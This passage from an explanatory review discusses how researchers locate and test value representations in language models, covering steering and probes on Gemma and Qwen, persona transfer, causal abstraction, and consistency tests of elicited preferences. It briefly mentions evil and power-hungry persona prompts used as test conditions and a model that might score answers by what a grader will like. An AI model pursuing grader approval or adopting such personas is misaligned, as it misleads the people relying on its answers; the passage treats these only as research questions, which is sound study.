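Gilg and colleagues used 150 pairs of tasks for the steering test that swung Gemma's choices from about 1% to about 99%. At the greatest strength, the added vector was 6% as long as the average activation vector in that layer. The swing was similar when one task was harmful and the other harmless.

Pushing only one task up or down shifted the model's choices about half as much as pushing one up and the other down. When both tasks were harmless, pushing one down was enough to make the model choose the other, but pushing one up did little. The researchers suspect that the model already values most harmless tasks highly, which would leave little room for an increase.

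The evil persona's instructions favour the harmful task, but it picked the harmless task when the researchers used the vector to push that task up. The effect therefore cannot be explained by the model following the persona prompt more closely. Other explanations remain possible, such as the vector making a task more salient to the model without making it more attractive.

The range of strengths also calls for some caution, and the researchers describe it as exploratory. They chose the layer and tried strengths up to 0.05 on a separate sample of 50 pairs, then extended the range to 0.06 after seeing results on the 150 pairs, 38 of which contained a task from the earlier sample. A new set of pairs might give endpoints less extreme than 1% and 99%, but these choices are very unlikely to have created such a large change, since a random direction produced none.

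The failure on Qwen is a more serious limit. The largest swing at any of the six layers tested was 6 percentage points, compared with 94 on Gemma. Strengths of up to 2, forty times the usual limit, produced a swing of at most 17 points, with no steady trend. The pilot used only ten pairs, and Qwen's design may be partly responsible. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text through a few of its many subnetworks, and pushing along a single direction tends to work less well in such models. Even so, by the researchers' own three tests, they have found an evaluative representation in Gemma but only a good predictor in Qwen.

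On Gemma, steering worked mainly between layers 17 and 26. In another experiment, the researchers ran the same two tasks in both orders, then copied the activations at the end of the user's turn from one run into the other. Copying a single layer from 28 to 34 reversed the model's choice more than half the time, while copying one from layer 35 onward had almost no effect. Gemma seems to evaluate the tasks as it reads them, store a choice at the end of the prompt, and then act on it. This fits Butlin's suggestion that evaluative states feed into further processing, although the researchers call the evidence tentative.

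They also tested whether Gemma needs the direction at all. If v is the direction, scaled to length 1, then

h′ = h − (h·v)v

removes it from an activation vector h and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. With the direction gone, Gemma made the same choice as before in 98–99% of pairs, even when the researchers removed it at the layer where steering worked best. Removing a random direction was more disruptive, with agreement between 75% and 96%.

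This result makes it hard to equate the direction with the model's values. Pushing along the direction can decide nearly every choice, yet Gemma chooses almost exactly the same way when it is removed. The researchers' simplest explanation is that the computation is spread over enough other directions that losing one makes little difference. They also say that removing one dimension out of 5,376 may be too small a change to matter, though that doesn't fit well with the larger effect of removing random directions.

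Other directions also carry information about preferences. The researchers removed the first probe's direction, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated the process. On familiar kinds of task, the later probes predicted utilities almost as well as the first. On new topics they were much less accurate, which suggests that they had mostly learned which topics the model likes. However, the second direction tracked preferences under a range of persona prompts about as well as the first, with a median correlation of 0.55 compared with 0.58. The first direction is the best single predictor of Gemma's preferences on unfamiliar topics, but it does not capture everything that changes when the model adopts a different persona.

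### One direction for several characters

A probe trained on the Assistant's choices might encode only what the Assistant likes. To test this, Gilg and colleagues applied it to six other characters: an evil one, Aura, a mathematician, a power-hungry strategist, a contrarian and a slacker. They defined each character with a paragraph of instructions and measured its preferences separately.

If the probe had simply reproduced the Assistant's preferences, its scores should have correlated with the evil character's utilities at about −0.146, as the Assistant's own utilities do. But when the researchers applied the probe to the model's activations as it played that character, the correlation was +0.243. The two characters therefore share something that the probe can detect. The signal is weak, accounting for only about 6% of the variation, but for every pair among the seven characters, a probe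 trained on one predicted the other's utilities better than the correlation between their utilities would suggest.

Steering transferred much more strongly. Pushing along the Assistant's direction shifted each of the other characters' choices by 81 to 96 percentage points. The same push also affected open-ended answers, but what it promoted depended on which character the model was playing. When the model played the evil character and talked about itself, an automated judge's average rating of how evil it sounded rose from 3.14 to 4.9, while the Assistant's rating stayed at the bottom of the scale at every steering strength.

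There is also considerable evidence that the characters differ internally. When a probe trained on one of the six prompted characters was applied to another's activations, its scores had an average correlation of 0.43 with the second character's preferences and 0.674 with the first's, so they still matched the first character better. Training on four characters instead of one, with the same total number of tasks, raised the average transfer from 0.49 to 0.71.

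The probes for different characters also pointed in very different directions, with an average cosine of 0.09, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The researchers warn against reading too much into this, because probes with different weights can still pick up the same information. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* gives more reason to expect real differences. It reports that the direction for a trait such as assertiveness depends on which persona the model is playing when researchers extract it, and that these differences affect how well the directions work for steering and detection.

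Transfer was weakest when the character came from training rather than a prompt. Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on 1,485 examples to make it sadistic, and its preferences changed as intended. A probe trained and tested on the sadistic model reached a correlation of 0.71, but almost nothing transferred between that model and the default Assistant. The Assistant's probe scored −0.10 on the sadistic model, and the sadistic model's probe scored 0.05 on the Assistant.

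Fine-tuning cannot be the whole explanation, because on the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the ordinary model's probe beat the same utility-correlation baseline for all eleven fine-tuned characters tested. The sadist may be further from the Assistant than most of those characters. Gilg and colleagues also suggest that larger models may keep their characters' preferences more separate, while smaller ones have to represent them in the same space.

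The researchers have since softened their description of these results. In a May 2026 abstract, they called the preference representation "largely shared across personas". In the October version, they conclude that some preference information transfers between prompted personas, that transfer to fine-tuned ones has limits, and that the picture is "not yet conclusive". The later wording fits the evidence better. Steering shows that very different characters respond to the same direction, but predictions for the evil character are weak and transfer to the sadist is near zero, so it remains unclear how much of the underlying mechanism the characters share.

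These results also bear on whose values a probe finds. Butlin thinks that the evaluative representations in language models seem to come more from persona modelling than from reinforcement learning. If so, the score for a debugging task may reflect how the current character would evaluate the task, and the same network could have different values when it plays a different character.

### Emotion concepts and an axis for "good" and "true"

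Other researchers have found directions with evaluative content without starting from choices between tasks. According to Gilg and colleagues, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories conditioned on different emotions. Sofroniew's team used differences between average activations to identify 171 directions for emotion concepts, and showed that these directions influence what the model writes.

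An emotion direction may influence what a model writes without influencing what it prefers. A model needs some representation of fear to write about a frightened character, even if nothing is unfavourable to the model itself. To pass the three tests, an emotion direction would also have to follow the model's preferences as they change and make the model more or less likely to pick an option. Butlin cites the emotion work alongside the preference vector as possible evidence of evaluative representations in language models, and lists task choice and error detection among the effects on action.

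In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) asked Qwen2.5-14B whether it supported or opposed each of 175 statements, such as "Abortion should be a legal option". They then used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the model's activations varied most. Unlike a probe, this method does not fit the direction to the model's answers, although they had chosen a roughly equal mix of statements that the model supported and opposed. At layer 28 of 48, the direction accounted for 26.3% of the variation in activations and correlated at 0.892 with the model's decisions.

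Steering along it changed the model's opinions and also its judgments of whether news headlines were positive or negative, even though the headline task used different answer letters. It influenced choices between words such as "correct" and "incorrect", but had no significant effect on neutral pairs such as "apple" and "banana". The effect on the original opinion questions is less informative, because the researchers chose the range of steering strengths in which the model's average answer to those questions moved steadily in one direction.

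The direction also appears to encode whether a claim is true, so Lu and colleagues call it the valence-assent axis. They asked the model to judge statements about the order of letters in the alphabet and derived a separate truth axis from its activations. The statements' positions along the two axes correlated at 0.995. But if true and false statements form two tight groups, any two directions that separate the groups will give a correlation close to 1, even if the directions themselves differ noticeably.

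Steering is better evidence of a link. When steered towards the wrong answer, the model endorsed the claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, reasoning that "i" comes before "h". Stronger steering away from the truth made such consistent but false arguments more likely in all eight models tested. In smaller models, the axis matched the model's own answers better than the correct ones, which suggests that it tracks what a model accepts rather than what is true.

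A direction that combines "good" with "true" is hard to interpret as evidence of a model's values. Supporting a statement about abortion means both agreeing with a sentence and favouring a policy, so opinion questions cannot separate agreement from preference. The probe that Gilg and colleagues trained has a similar ambiguity. It scores true statements above false ones, by about 1.9 standard deviations on Gemma and 1.27 on Qwen. They take this as evidence that the direction has a consistent evaluative meaning across very different contexts, but it could also encode how ready the model is to go along with a claim or request. True statements about terrible events would help separate these readings, because a model can accept that an earthquake killed thousands of people without favouring that outcome.

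## The view that a surrogate must match the network's own computation

Steering and removal give conflicting evidence about how much Gemma's preference direction matters, so it is hard to tell what the direction does when nobody interferes with it. Some researchers therefore set a stricter standard, under which a surrogate explains a model's choices only if it is a small causal model whose parts correspond to parts of the network. Changing a part of the surrogate should then have the same effect on the output as changing the matching part of the network.

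Researchers call a match between a surrogate and the network's own computation *causal abstraction*. It requires more than a close fit to the network's choices, because two surrogates can predict the same choices while describing different steps that lead to them.

### A value claim as a causal model

Suppose a model picks a debugging task (A) over a limerick (B), and someone claims that it does so because it values debugging more. Written as a causal model, the claim has three steps:

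1. Score option A.
2. Score option B.
3. Choose the option with the higher score.

A network could make the same choice in other ways. It might label one task as code and the other as verse, then apply a rule that favors code over verse. It might also compare the two texts directly, without scoring either.

An *interchange intervention* can help separate these possibilities. The researcher runs the network on one input, called the base, and partway through replaces some of its activations with those from a second input, called the source. Suppose that in the base, A scores 3 and B scores 2, so the network picks A. The source contains a dull spreadsheet task that scores 1. The researcher replaces the state that carries A's score with the state that carries the spreadsheet task's score. The causal model now compares 1 with 2, so the network should choose B, even though its prompt still describes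 the debugging task.

In other swaps, a source task worth 2.5 should leave the choice at A, because 2.5 is still more than 2. A sonnet worth 4 should also leave the choice at A, but if the state only meant "this is code", swapping in the sonnet's state would remove A's advantage. Steering gives less exact predictions than swapping, because the added vector may push the score to a level that no real task produces, while a swap always inserts a value that the network computed for an actual input.

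*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of these predictions that come true:

IIA = (swaps after which the network and the causal model give the same output) / (all swaps tested)

Under the strict definition in the benchmark paper *MIB* (2025), the causal model is an abstraction of the network only if every swap gives the same result in both. Real networks rarely meet this standard, so researchers report the share of swaps that match, which depends heavily on which swaps they include. If only 20 swaps in 100 should change the choice, a network whose choice never changed would still score 80%.

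The measure is also limited because it compares final outputs and takes no account of the causal model's variables or mechanisms, as *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out. A high score therefore supports a claim about the intermediate steps without checking them directly.

### How to find the right part of the network

All of this requires the researcher to know which part of the network carries A's score. That part can be hard to find by looking at groups of neurons, because networks often spread one variable across many neurons, each of which also helps to encode other things.

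Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a network small enough to check by hand. It receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. Its two hidden neurons compute

h₁ = x₁ cos 20° − x₂ sin 20°

h₂ = x₁ sin 20° + x₂ cos 20°

and it answers "true" when h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8, which gives the right answer for all four inputs.

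The natural causal model has one variable per input, but h₁, the apparent match for the first variable, doesn't behave like it. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, changing the first variable from 0 to 1 should change the answer to "true". Copying h₁ from the source gives a sum of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the answer stays "false".

The network holds the variable, but along a direction that matches neither neuron. If the researcher first rotates the pair of activations by −20°, the two new coordinates are exactly x₁ and x₂. Copying the first coordinate and rotating back gives 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88, and the answer becomes "true".

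Nobody can guess the right rotation in a layer with thousands of neurons. *Distributed alignment search*, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in the same paper, learns it from examples:

1. The researcher writes down the causal model, picks a layer, and decides how many dimensions each variable gets.
2. The search starts from some rotation R of that layer's activations.
3. It runs the network on a base and a source input and rotates both sets of activations with R.
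4. It replaces the base's coordinates for one variable with the source's, rotates the result back, and lets the network finish its run.
5. It compares the network's output with the output of the causal model after the same swap.
6. It adjusts R slightly to reduce the mismatch, then repeats the process with new pairs. The network and the causal model stay fixed throughout.

When a variable has only one dimension, steps 3 and 4 amount to

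h′ = h_base + ((h_source − h_base)·v) v

where v is the direction the search has found, scaled to length 1. The component along v comes from the source, and everything at right angles to v stays as it was in the base run.

The researcher still has to choose the number of dimensions by trial and error. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes Boundless DAS, a version of the method that learns this number too.

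### What the test can reject

The best argument for this standard is that it can reject a causal model that predicts behaviour perfectly. Geiger and colleagues trained small networks to judge whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. Two causal models of this task always give the right answer. One works out whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. The other only stores the first object and makes every comparison in the final step.

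The search found a perfect match for the first model in the first layer of a three-layer network with 16 neurons per layer. For the model that remembers the first object, accuracy stayed between 49% and 55% in every layer and setting, compared with about 50% for guessing. A search limited to groups of neurons reached only 60% even for the first model, so without the rotation the researchers would probably have rejected the right answer. These accuracies were measured on the data used to fit the rotation, which makes the high ones weaker evidence but doesn't weaken the low ones.

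A second experiment in the same paper shows how a perfect match can mislead. The researchers studied BERT, an early language model, on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". They found a subspace that behaved exactly like a variable for whether the first word implies the second. But they could split that subspace almost perfectly into two parts, each representing the identity of one word. BERT had stored the two words separately and had not yet computed the relation between them.

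Similarly, a subspace that passes every test for "A's score" might hold only A's topic, which a later layer turns into a preference. Anyone who finds a match for a score should try to break the score down in the same way.

### When the map can be anything

A rotation is only one way to translate activations into variables, and the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the translation, which they call an alignment map, can be any reversible function. They proved that the test then becomes empty. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

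1. The possible inputs form a list, finite or infinite, as strings of text do.
2. No layer loses information, so different inputs always lead to different activations.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation vector that would produce it.
4. The network is big enough to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

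Under these assumptions, every algorithm that solves the task matches the network perfectly under some alignment map. The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues also prove that transformers, the design behind most language models, almost surely satisfy the second assumption before training. The third can fail in some language models, though probably not often.

The proof relies on how much freedom the map has. The network has countably many possible inputs, so it produces at most countably many activation vectors, but even a single coordinate can take uncountably many values. The map can therefore give each activation vector its own number in every coordinate. Each coordinate then identifies the entire input, so any variable the algorithm needs can be calculated from it.

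Swapping coordinates creates combinations that no ordinary input produces. The map can translate each combination into an unused activation vector that makes the network give the answer the algorithm requires, and the third assumption ensures that such a vector exists. In effect, the map is an enormous lookup table that computes the algorithm's answer, and the rest of the network only outputs it.

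If a surrogate counted as matching the network whenever it led to the same choices, a match could not show what the model values. Suppose a model always picks debugging over limericks. "It scores usefulness", "it scores the amount of code" and "it scores the length of the answer" would all count as perfect matches, as long as they led to those choices.

The theorem guarantees only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether one could be learned. They replaced the rotation with a small reversible neural network and applied it to Pythia, a family of language models, using sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the correct continuation is "Juana". Their candidate algorithm outputs whichever of the two names is not repeated.

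The map reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% on randomly initialised Pythia models, which have learned nothing and can't do the task. The problem is wider than the theorem suggests, because these models break its fifth assumption.

Training affected how complex the map had to be. The largest model tested, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task at around step 3,000. An eight-layer map matched the model almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers did so only later in training, and rotations came close only once training had finished. Their accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance on the task.

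So finding the simplest map that works may give better evidence than measuring how accurate a powerful map is. But there is no agreed way to trade simplicity off against accuracy. Sutter and colleagues note that researchers had the same argument about probes some years ago and never settled it.

### Restricting the map

An obvious response is to allow only linear maps, and one of Sutter and colleagues' own experiments supports it. They used a task that two algorithms solve equally well:

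(P and Q) or (Q and R)

Q and (P or R)

P, Q and R each stand for whether a certain pair of inputs match. The two formulas always give the same result but use different intermediate steps. The researchers trained one set of networks to use the first formula and another to use the second, then looked for both formulas in each set.

With linear maps, the formula a network was trained on matched almost perfectly. The other formula scored about 75% in networks trained on the first formula and about 65% in those trained on the second. With non-linear maps, these gaps almost disappeared.

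This is encouraging, but the test was easy for linear maps. Training had forced each intermediate step into its own fixed group of neurons, so a linear map could always find it. A language model that learns a preference through ordinary training has no such constraint.

Linear maps can also find things that aren't there. Geiger and colleagues ran their search on untrained networks that performed at chance. The search failed on small networks, but its accuracy rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input, because a big random network contains more accidental structure to exploit. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some linear maps imitate a hypothesised variable by linking features that have no causal connection, such as the gender of a sentence's subject and whether its verb is singular or plural. In the Pythia experiments, linear maps sometimes scored higher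 than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that the maps themselves had learned part of the task.

### Requiring the match to generalise

A lookup table should fail on entries it has never seen. In the original Pythia experiment, the training and test data shared names but no sentences. When Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment with no names in common between the two sets, even their complex maps no longer matched the untrained model. On the trained model, the non-linear map still matched perfectly and the linear one did reasonably well.

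This answers the theorem more directly than a ban on complex maps does, because it rejected the empty match and kept the plausible one. For a value claim, the equivalent would be to find the score's subspace using some topics and test it on others, as Gilg and colleagues did with their probes.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a philosophical reason for the same requirement. They compare the theorem to arguments by Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who claimed that almost any physical system implements any program under a loose enough definition of implementation. Geiger, Harding and Icard are willing to accept that a network implements every algorithm it can be matched to, even through a very strange map. In principle, you can still use such a map to control the network. But they deny that every algorithm a network implements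 explains its behaviour.

On their account, an explanation should help people predict what a system will do in cases they haven't studied, including on new inputs and after further training. They give the example of a child who can tell whether two shapes and two faces show the same relation. If she has learned to judge sameness within each pair and then compare the results, she should also manage a pair of arrows, provided she can tell up from down. If she relies on a lookup table of shapes and faces, there is no reason to expect this.

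They also cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who located causal variables with linear maps and used those variables to predict how well language models would do on altered tasks. In one task, the model judges whether a price lies between two numbers, and the alteration might be a change of currency.

This account fits value claims well, because people usually ask what a model values in order to predict its conduct in new situations. But if prediction is the goal, a utility model fitted to the network's choices might do just as well without anyone looking inside the network. The interchange test is worth using when several surrogates predict the known choices equally well but disagree about new ones, because it can rule some of them out before the new situation arises.

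### Several algorithms in one network

More than one surrogate may match the network's own computation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained tiny networks on simple logical functions so that they could check every possible match. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The researchers tried only two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

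This search only paired groups of neurons with steps of the algorithm, so the multiple perfect matches were not due to complex maps. The median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match.

If several matches exist, whether that matters depends on how they differ. Some place the same algorithm in different neurons. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that even exact agreement under interventions doesn't reveal where the network represents each variable. The location of the score matters little to someone who only wants to know what a model values.

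Different algorithms are a bigger problem. Suppose one causal model scores each answer by how much it helps the user, and another by how much the grader will like it. If both match the network on every swap tested, the match is no evidence for either over the other, and the two may lead to very different behaviour later. Méloux and colleagues mention a pragmatic view that an explanation only has to support prediction and control, so having several is harmless. That is reasonable as long as the explanations agree about the cases people care about, which a researcher can't find out by testing only one of them.

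These were toy networks, and nobody knows how many algorithms fit a large language model. One mildly hopeful result is that the number of matches fell as a network learned more functions at once, up to about four, perhaps because it had less spare capacity for each. A value that a model uses in many kinds of decisions may likewise be easier to identify than one that appears in a single choice test.

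### What linearity buys

A linear map can rotate activations but can't encode a table of special cases, so the network must do most of the computation for a match to succeed. That makes a failed match informative. Linear maps can also show where a variable is represented. In the task with two pairs of objects, they found the two judgements of sameness in the first layer but no longer found them by the third. When Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment with non-linear maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer showed where the judgements were represented.

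Linear maps may also suit the way networks work, because later layers can easily read a quantity that lies along a direction. Geiger, Harding and Icard say that no large pretrained language model is known to store a causal variable non-linearly. They add that such models do have features that need several dimensions, and that small recurrent networks sometimes use clearly non-linear codes. The lack of counterexamples in large models is weaker evidence than it sounds, since most of the research they review looked only for linear structure.

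Linearity therefore remains an assumption. A failed linear search doesn't prove that a model has no score for its options, because the score may have a form the search can't detect. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear hypothesis in their Pythia results but admit they can't formally justify the preference.

### Tests on value variables

A brief search turned up no published interchange test on a value variable, though one may exist. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) applies the method to a neighbouring problem, how models track beliefs. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) comes closer to values. It studies which number a model picks when several would satisfy the request, and reports that editing activations shifts the model's preference among them. But "preference" here means only how the model divides probability among valid answers, and the paper does not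 identify the minimal circuit that produces the choice.

Gilg and colleagues have most of what a proper test for Gemma would need, including a utility for each task and a candidate direction for the score. They also copied activations between runs, which is a kind of interchange intervention. But they replaced a whole layer at once, so the experiment helped to locate the stored choice, not the score of either task.

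The missing experiment would replace only the component along the preference direction with the value from a third task whose utility is known. The result is hard to predict. The steering results suggest that the choice would follow the new value, but removing the direction altogether made little difference to Gemma's choices, which suggests that it might not.

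## The view that fitted values reflect the question or the role, not the model

Even if a swap test located the score behind Gemma's choices, that score might apply only to one kind of question, or only to the character Gemma was playing when it answered. Some sceptics about fitted values think the test creates much of the preference it appears to measure. Others accept that a model's preferences are consistent but attribute them to a role, such as the helpful Assistant, rather than to the network that plays it.

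### Changes that should not matter

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, put 180 questions from international opinion surveys to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each question had four possible answers, from strong agreement to strong disagreement. They reversed the order of the scale, and separately changed whether the model replied with a number or with the words of the answer. They compared the effects with the differences between people in 15 countries, which had a standard deviation of 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reformatting the question often moved a model's answers by more than that.

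They also measured values less directly. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters into pairs that expressed opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, and the five models judged 600 pairs. The researchers varied whether the models compared the letters or rated them separately, how many points the scale had, whether the models explained themselves first, and whether they played a hiring manager, an applicant or a career coach. Each change significantly shifted the ratings on at least three of the six cultural dimensions. A shift is easier to excuse when the model reasons first, because it may notice something relevant, than when the scale is reversed, because a person's values don't depend on which end comes first.

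Their most direct challenge to fitted utilities concerns the exchange rates between lives. They asked GPT-4o about the same countries as Mazeika and colleagues, comparing every pair in both directions. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, GPT-4o favoured lives in some countries over others, much as in the original study. When they added a "No preference" option, GPT-4o chose it every time.

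This is hard to reconcile with a literal exchange rate. A model that valued one Japanese life as much as ten American ones should clearly prefer one Japanese life to one American life. But the result doesn't prove equal concern, because "no preference" is the safe answer about nationality, and a person with a mild bias might give it too. The forced answers still show a consistent lean, which could matter if the model had to choose without a neutral option.

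### Order effects and what averaging can fix

In an early test of order effects, Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024) asked models to compare pairs of answers to exam questions (*Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*). GPT-4o preferred the same answer in both orders for only 67.1% of pairs, compared with about 50% expected from random choices. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) found significant position effects in all 18 model configurations that gave enough usable answers (*STONIC*). Ten favoured option A and eight option B. The largest effect raised the share of "A" answers from 50% to about 66%.

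Mazeika and colleagues respond to such findings by arguing that a model with no preference still has to answer "A" or "B", and expresses its indifference by always giving the same letter. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders. It chose $10,000 over the car in both orders, and the car over $1,000. Averaging over the two orders turns "always A" into a 50–50 result, which a utility model represents as equal utilities. Across many models, this averaging made the fitted utilities much better at predicting held-out choices.

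The averaging is sensible even if the letter doesn't express indifference. Suppose a model has a bias that adds a fixed amount to the score of option A. The bias would decide close calls but not choices between options with a bigger difference in score, which is the same pattern as with the car. But a 50–50 result could then hide a small real preference, so the fitted utilities would be least reliable for options of similar value.

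The reply accounts well for effects that depend only on position. It may also explain the low score on exam questions, because half the pairs drawn from four answers contain two wrong ones, and a model has little reason to prefer either. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), which tested 30 models on choices between short-term and long-term options, fits the reply too. Several model families reversed more than half their answers when the options swapped places, but mainly for horizons of one to five years, where the choice may be closest.

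Indifference does not explain GPT-4o's answers about lives. Khan and colleagues had already averaged over both orders, so indifference should have produced equal scores in the forced version too. Averaging is harder to justify for other changes of format. Swapping the order of the options reverses a position bias, so averaging cancels it out, but switching from numbered answers to words does not reverse a bias towards answering "2".

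Mazeika and colleagues have better evidence about changes of wording. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini ranked outcomes similarly in seven languages, with typing errors, with differently phrased questions, and with labels such as "Red" and "Blue" in place of letters. The rankings also stayed similar when the question came after long records of software work. These checks make it unlikely that the ranking depends on one exact prompt. But they all kept the forced choice between two outcomes, which is the feature that mattered in the test on lives.

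The worst results may also not generalise to newer models. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) reports that newer models answer much more consistently when the order or wording changes. They are also more neutral towards risk, and the paper suggests that they are stable because they increasingly calculate the expected value of each option. Their answers remained unstable when the prompt didn't settle whether to maximise a quantity or hold back for some unstated safety or moral reason. So the newer models' stability is partly evidence of a consistent method of calculation, and it is weakest where the model has to supply the values itself.

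### Improving one option slightly

A model that ranks a fixed list of options consistently might become inconsistent when someone adds a new one. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026), from the MINT research group, tested this with outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer A+ to B, where A+ is a version of A with more of what makes A desirable. If it prefers B to A+, its preferences form a cycle.

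The researchers built 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of one outcome from worst to best. One ladder runs from a human feeling a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes to a human feeling happier than ever before. They compared every rung with 30 fixed alternatives, asking each question 20 times, half in each order. If p₁ to p₇ are the shares of trials in which the model picks each rung over a given alternative, a coherent model should satisfy

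p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇

When 15 model configurations compared rungs of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average. But when those 15 and one further model compared each rung with a fixed alternative, the likelihood of choosing the rung never fell as the rungs improved in only 59.5% of sequences. In an example from GLM-4.5 Hybrid on the project's website, *Incoherent Values?*, the alternative was saving one alligator. The model became less likely to choose a person's happiness when that happiness improved from mild to ordinary, and again when it improved from the happiest moment of the person's life to something better still.

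The indifference reply doesn't apply to these failures, because the researchers averaged over both orders. Noise could explain some of them. If the true chance of choosing an outcome rises from 50% on one rung to 55% on the next, the better rung would score lower about 32% of the time in 20 independent trials of each. Ajayi and colleagues reduced this problem by setting the models to give their most likely answer, so repeated answers should vary less than in this example.

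The test can also be too easy, because a model that always saves the alligator, however happy the human becomes, produces a flat curve and passes. Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1% with reasoning on, but its average curve was notably flat.

The results weaken the claim that coherence grows with size. With reasoning off, the smallest GPT-5.4 model scored 25.3%, the middle one 54.1% and the largest 41.3%. Reasoning raised all three scores but lowered GLM-4.5 Hybrid's from 79.5% to 70.7%. Ajayi and colleagues also found less coherence on religion and personal freedom than on life and species, and suggest that models reproduce real disagreements in their training text. But those categories contained only one, three and four ladders respectively, so the comparison is very uncertain.

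A surrogate can still predict choices that fail this test. The researchers fitted a simple one in which every step up the ladder raises the odds of choosing the outcome by the same factor. They took pairs of held-out trials, one in which the model chose the ladder outcome and one in which it didn't. The surrogate gave the outcome a higher probability in the first trial for 91.8% of pairs, compared with 66.4% after they shuffled the rungs. The incoherence consists mostly of local dips in a rising curve, which make fine distinctions unreliable but leave the broad ranking usable.

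### Several rankings in one model

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for contradictions that persist when the prompt and the order of options stay fixed. They asked seven open-weight models which of two cities was larger, which isotope had the longer half-life, which joke was funnier, and which of two people a runaway car should hit. Write p(i,j) for the chance that a model picks i over j. If a single ranking with the same kind of noise on every option lies behind the answers, then whenever p(i,j) and p(j,k) are both at least one half,

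p(i,k) ≥ max(p(i,j), p(j,k))

Roughly, the best option should beat the worst at least as often as it beats the middle one. All the models broke this rule significantly. For instance, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

The rule is a little too strict as a test of the utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, because their model gives each outcome its own variance. Suppose three outcomes have means of 2, 1 and 0, and variances of 24, 0.5 and 0.5. The second beats the third 84% of the time, but the first beats the third only 66% of the time, because its utility varies so much. This breaks the rule without any cycle. No choice of variances can produce a full cycle like the one with the athlete, because with independent bell curves the outcome with the higher mean always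 wins more than half the time.

The violations also appeared in questions about city populations, which have right answers. A model that contradicts itself about three cities may still know a good deal about their sizes, so cyclic choices don't rule out preferences. Chawla and colleagues propose that each answer comes from one of several internally consistent rankings, picked at random. Combining the rankings can produce a cycle, just as a majority vote can be cyclic even when every voter is consistent. This mixture often predicted new choices better than a single ranking. For the runaway car, the effective number of rankings ranged from about 1 in Gemma 4 31B to nearly 5 in DeepSeek-R1 14B.

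If that is right, a single fitted utility function may be an average that matches none of the rankings that users encounter. The researchers say that models behave as if they had several rankings, but that they have not shown any mechanism inside the network.

### Ratings, choices and free answers

The format of the answer can matter as much as the wording of the question. Chetvergov and colleagues tested 35 configurations, mostly different open-weight models, on 5,144 situations such as everyday dilemmas and conflicts over AI policy. Each configuration rated possible responses one at a time, chose between pairs of them, and wrote its own answer.

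The ratings did predict the choices. Across the 17 configurations with usable data, models chose the response they had rated higher a median of about 73% of the time, with ties counted as half. In ten of those configurations, the effect passed every check the researchers had set in advance. This is more agreement than one would expect if the question alone created the preference, though there were still many reversals. In one situation, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice, but a different response won all eight of its paired comparisons. When GLM-4.7 wrote its own answer, it concentrated on legal options and safety.

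To compare free answers with the other formats, the researchers used programs that score text for ten basic values, such as security and benevolence, from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. The order of a model's values in its ratings had a median correlation of 0.73 with the order in its choices, but only 0.43 with the order in its free answers. Part of that drop may come from the scoring, since one program found no values in almost half of the free answers while another found several in nearly every one. The researchers could score too few answers to confirm a single value profile across formats, and they stress that this lack of evidence doesn't prove the profiles differ.

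They also trained linear probes on the models' activations. Probes trained to predict ratings in one collection of situations worked well on the others, but probes trained to predict choices did slightly worse on new collections than a baseline with shuffled labels. A probe's success can therefore depend on which kind of answer it was trained to predict, even when the situations are the same.

### Values that belong to a character

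A consistent set of preferences might still belong to a character the model simulates. Marks and colleagues describe a persona selection model, in which a language model learns to simulate many characters from text and later training refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the trained model behaves. They compare the network to an author. It makes sense to ask what a character in a novel wants, but the answer may tell us little about what the author wants.

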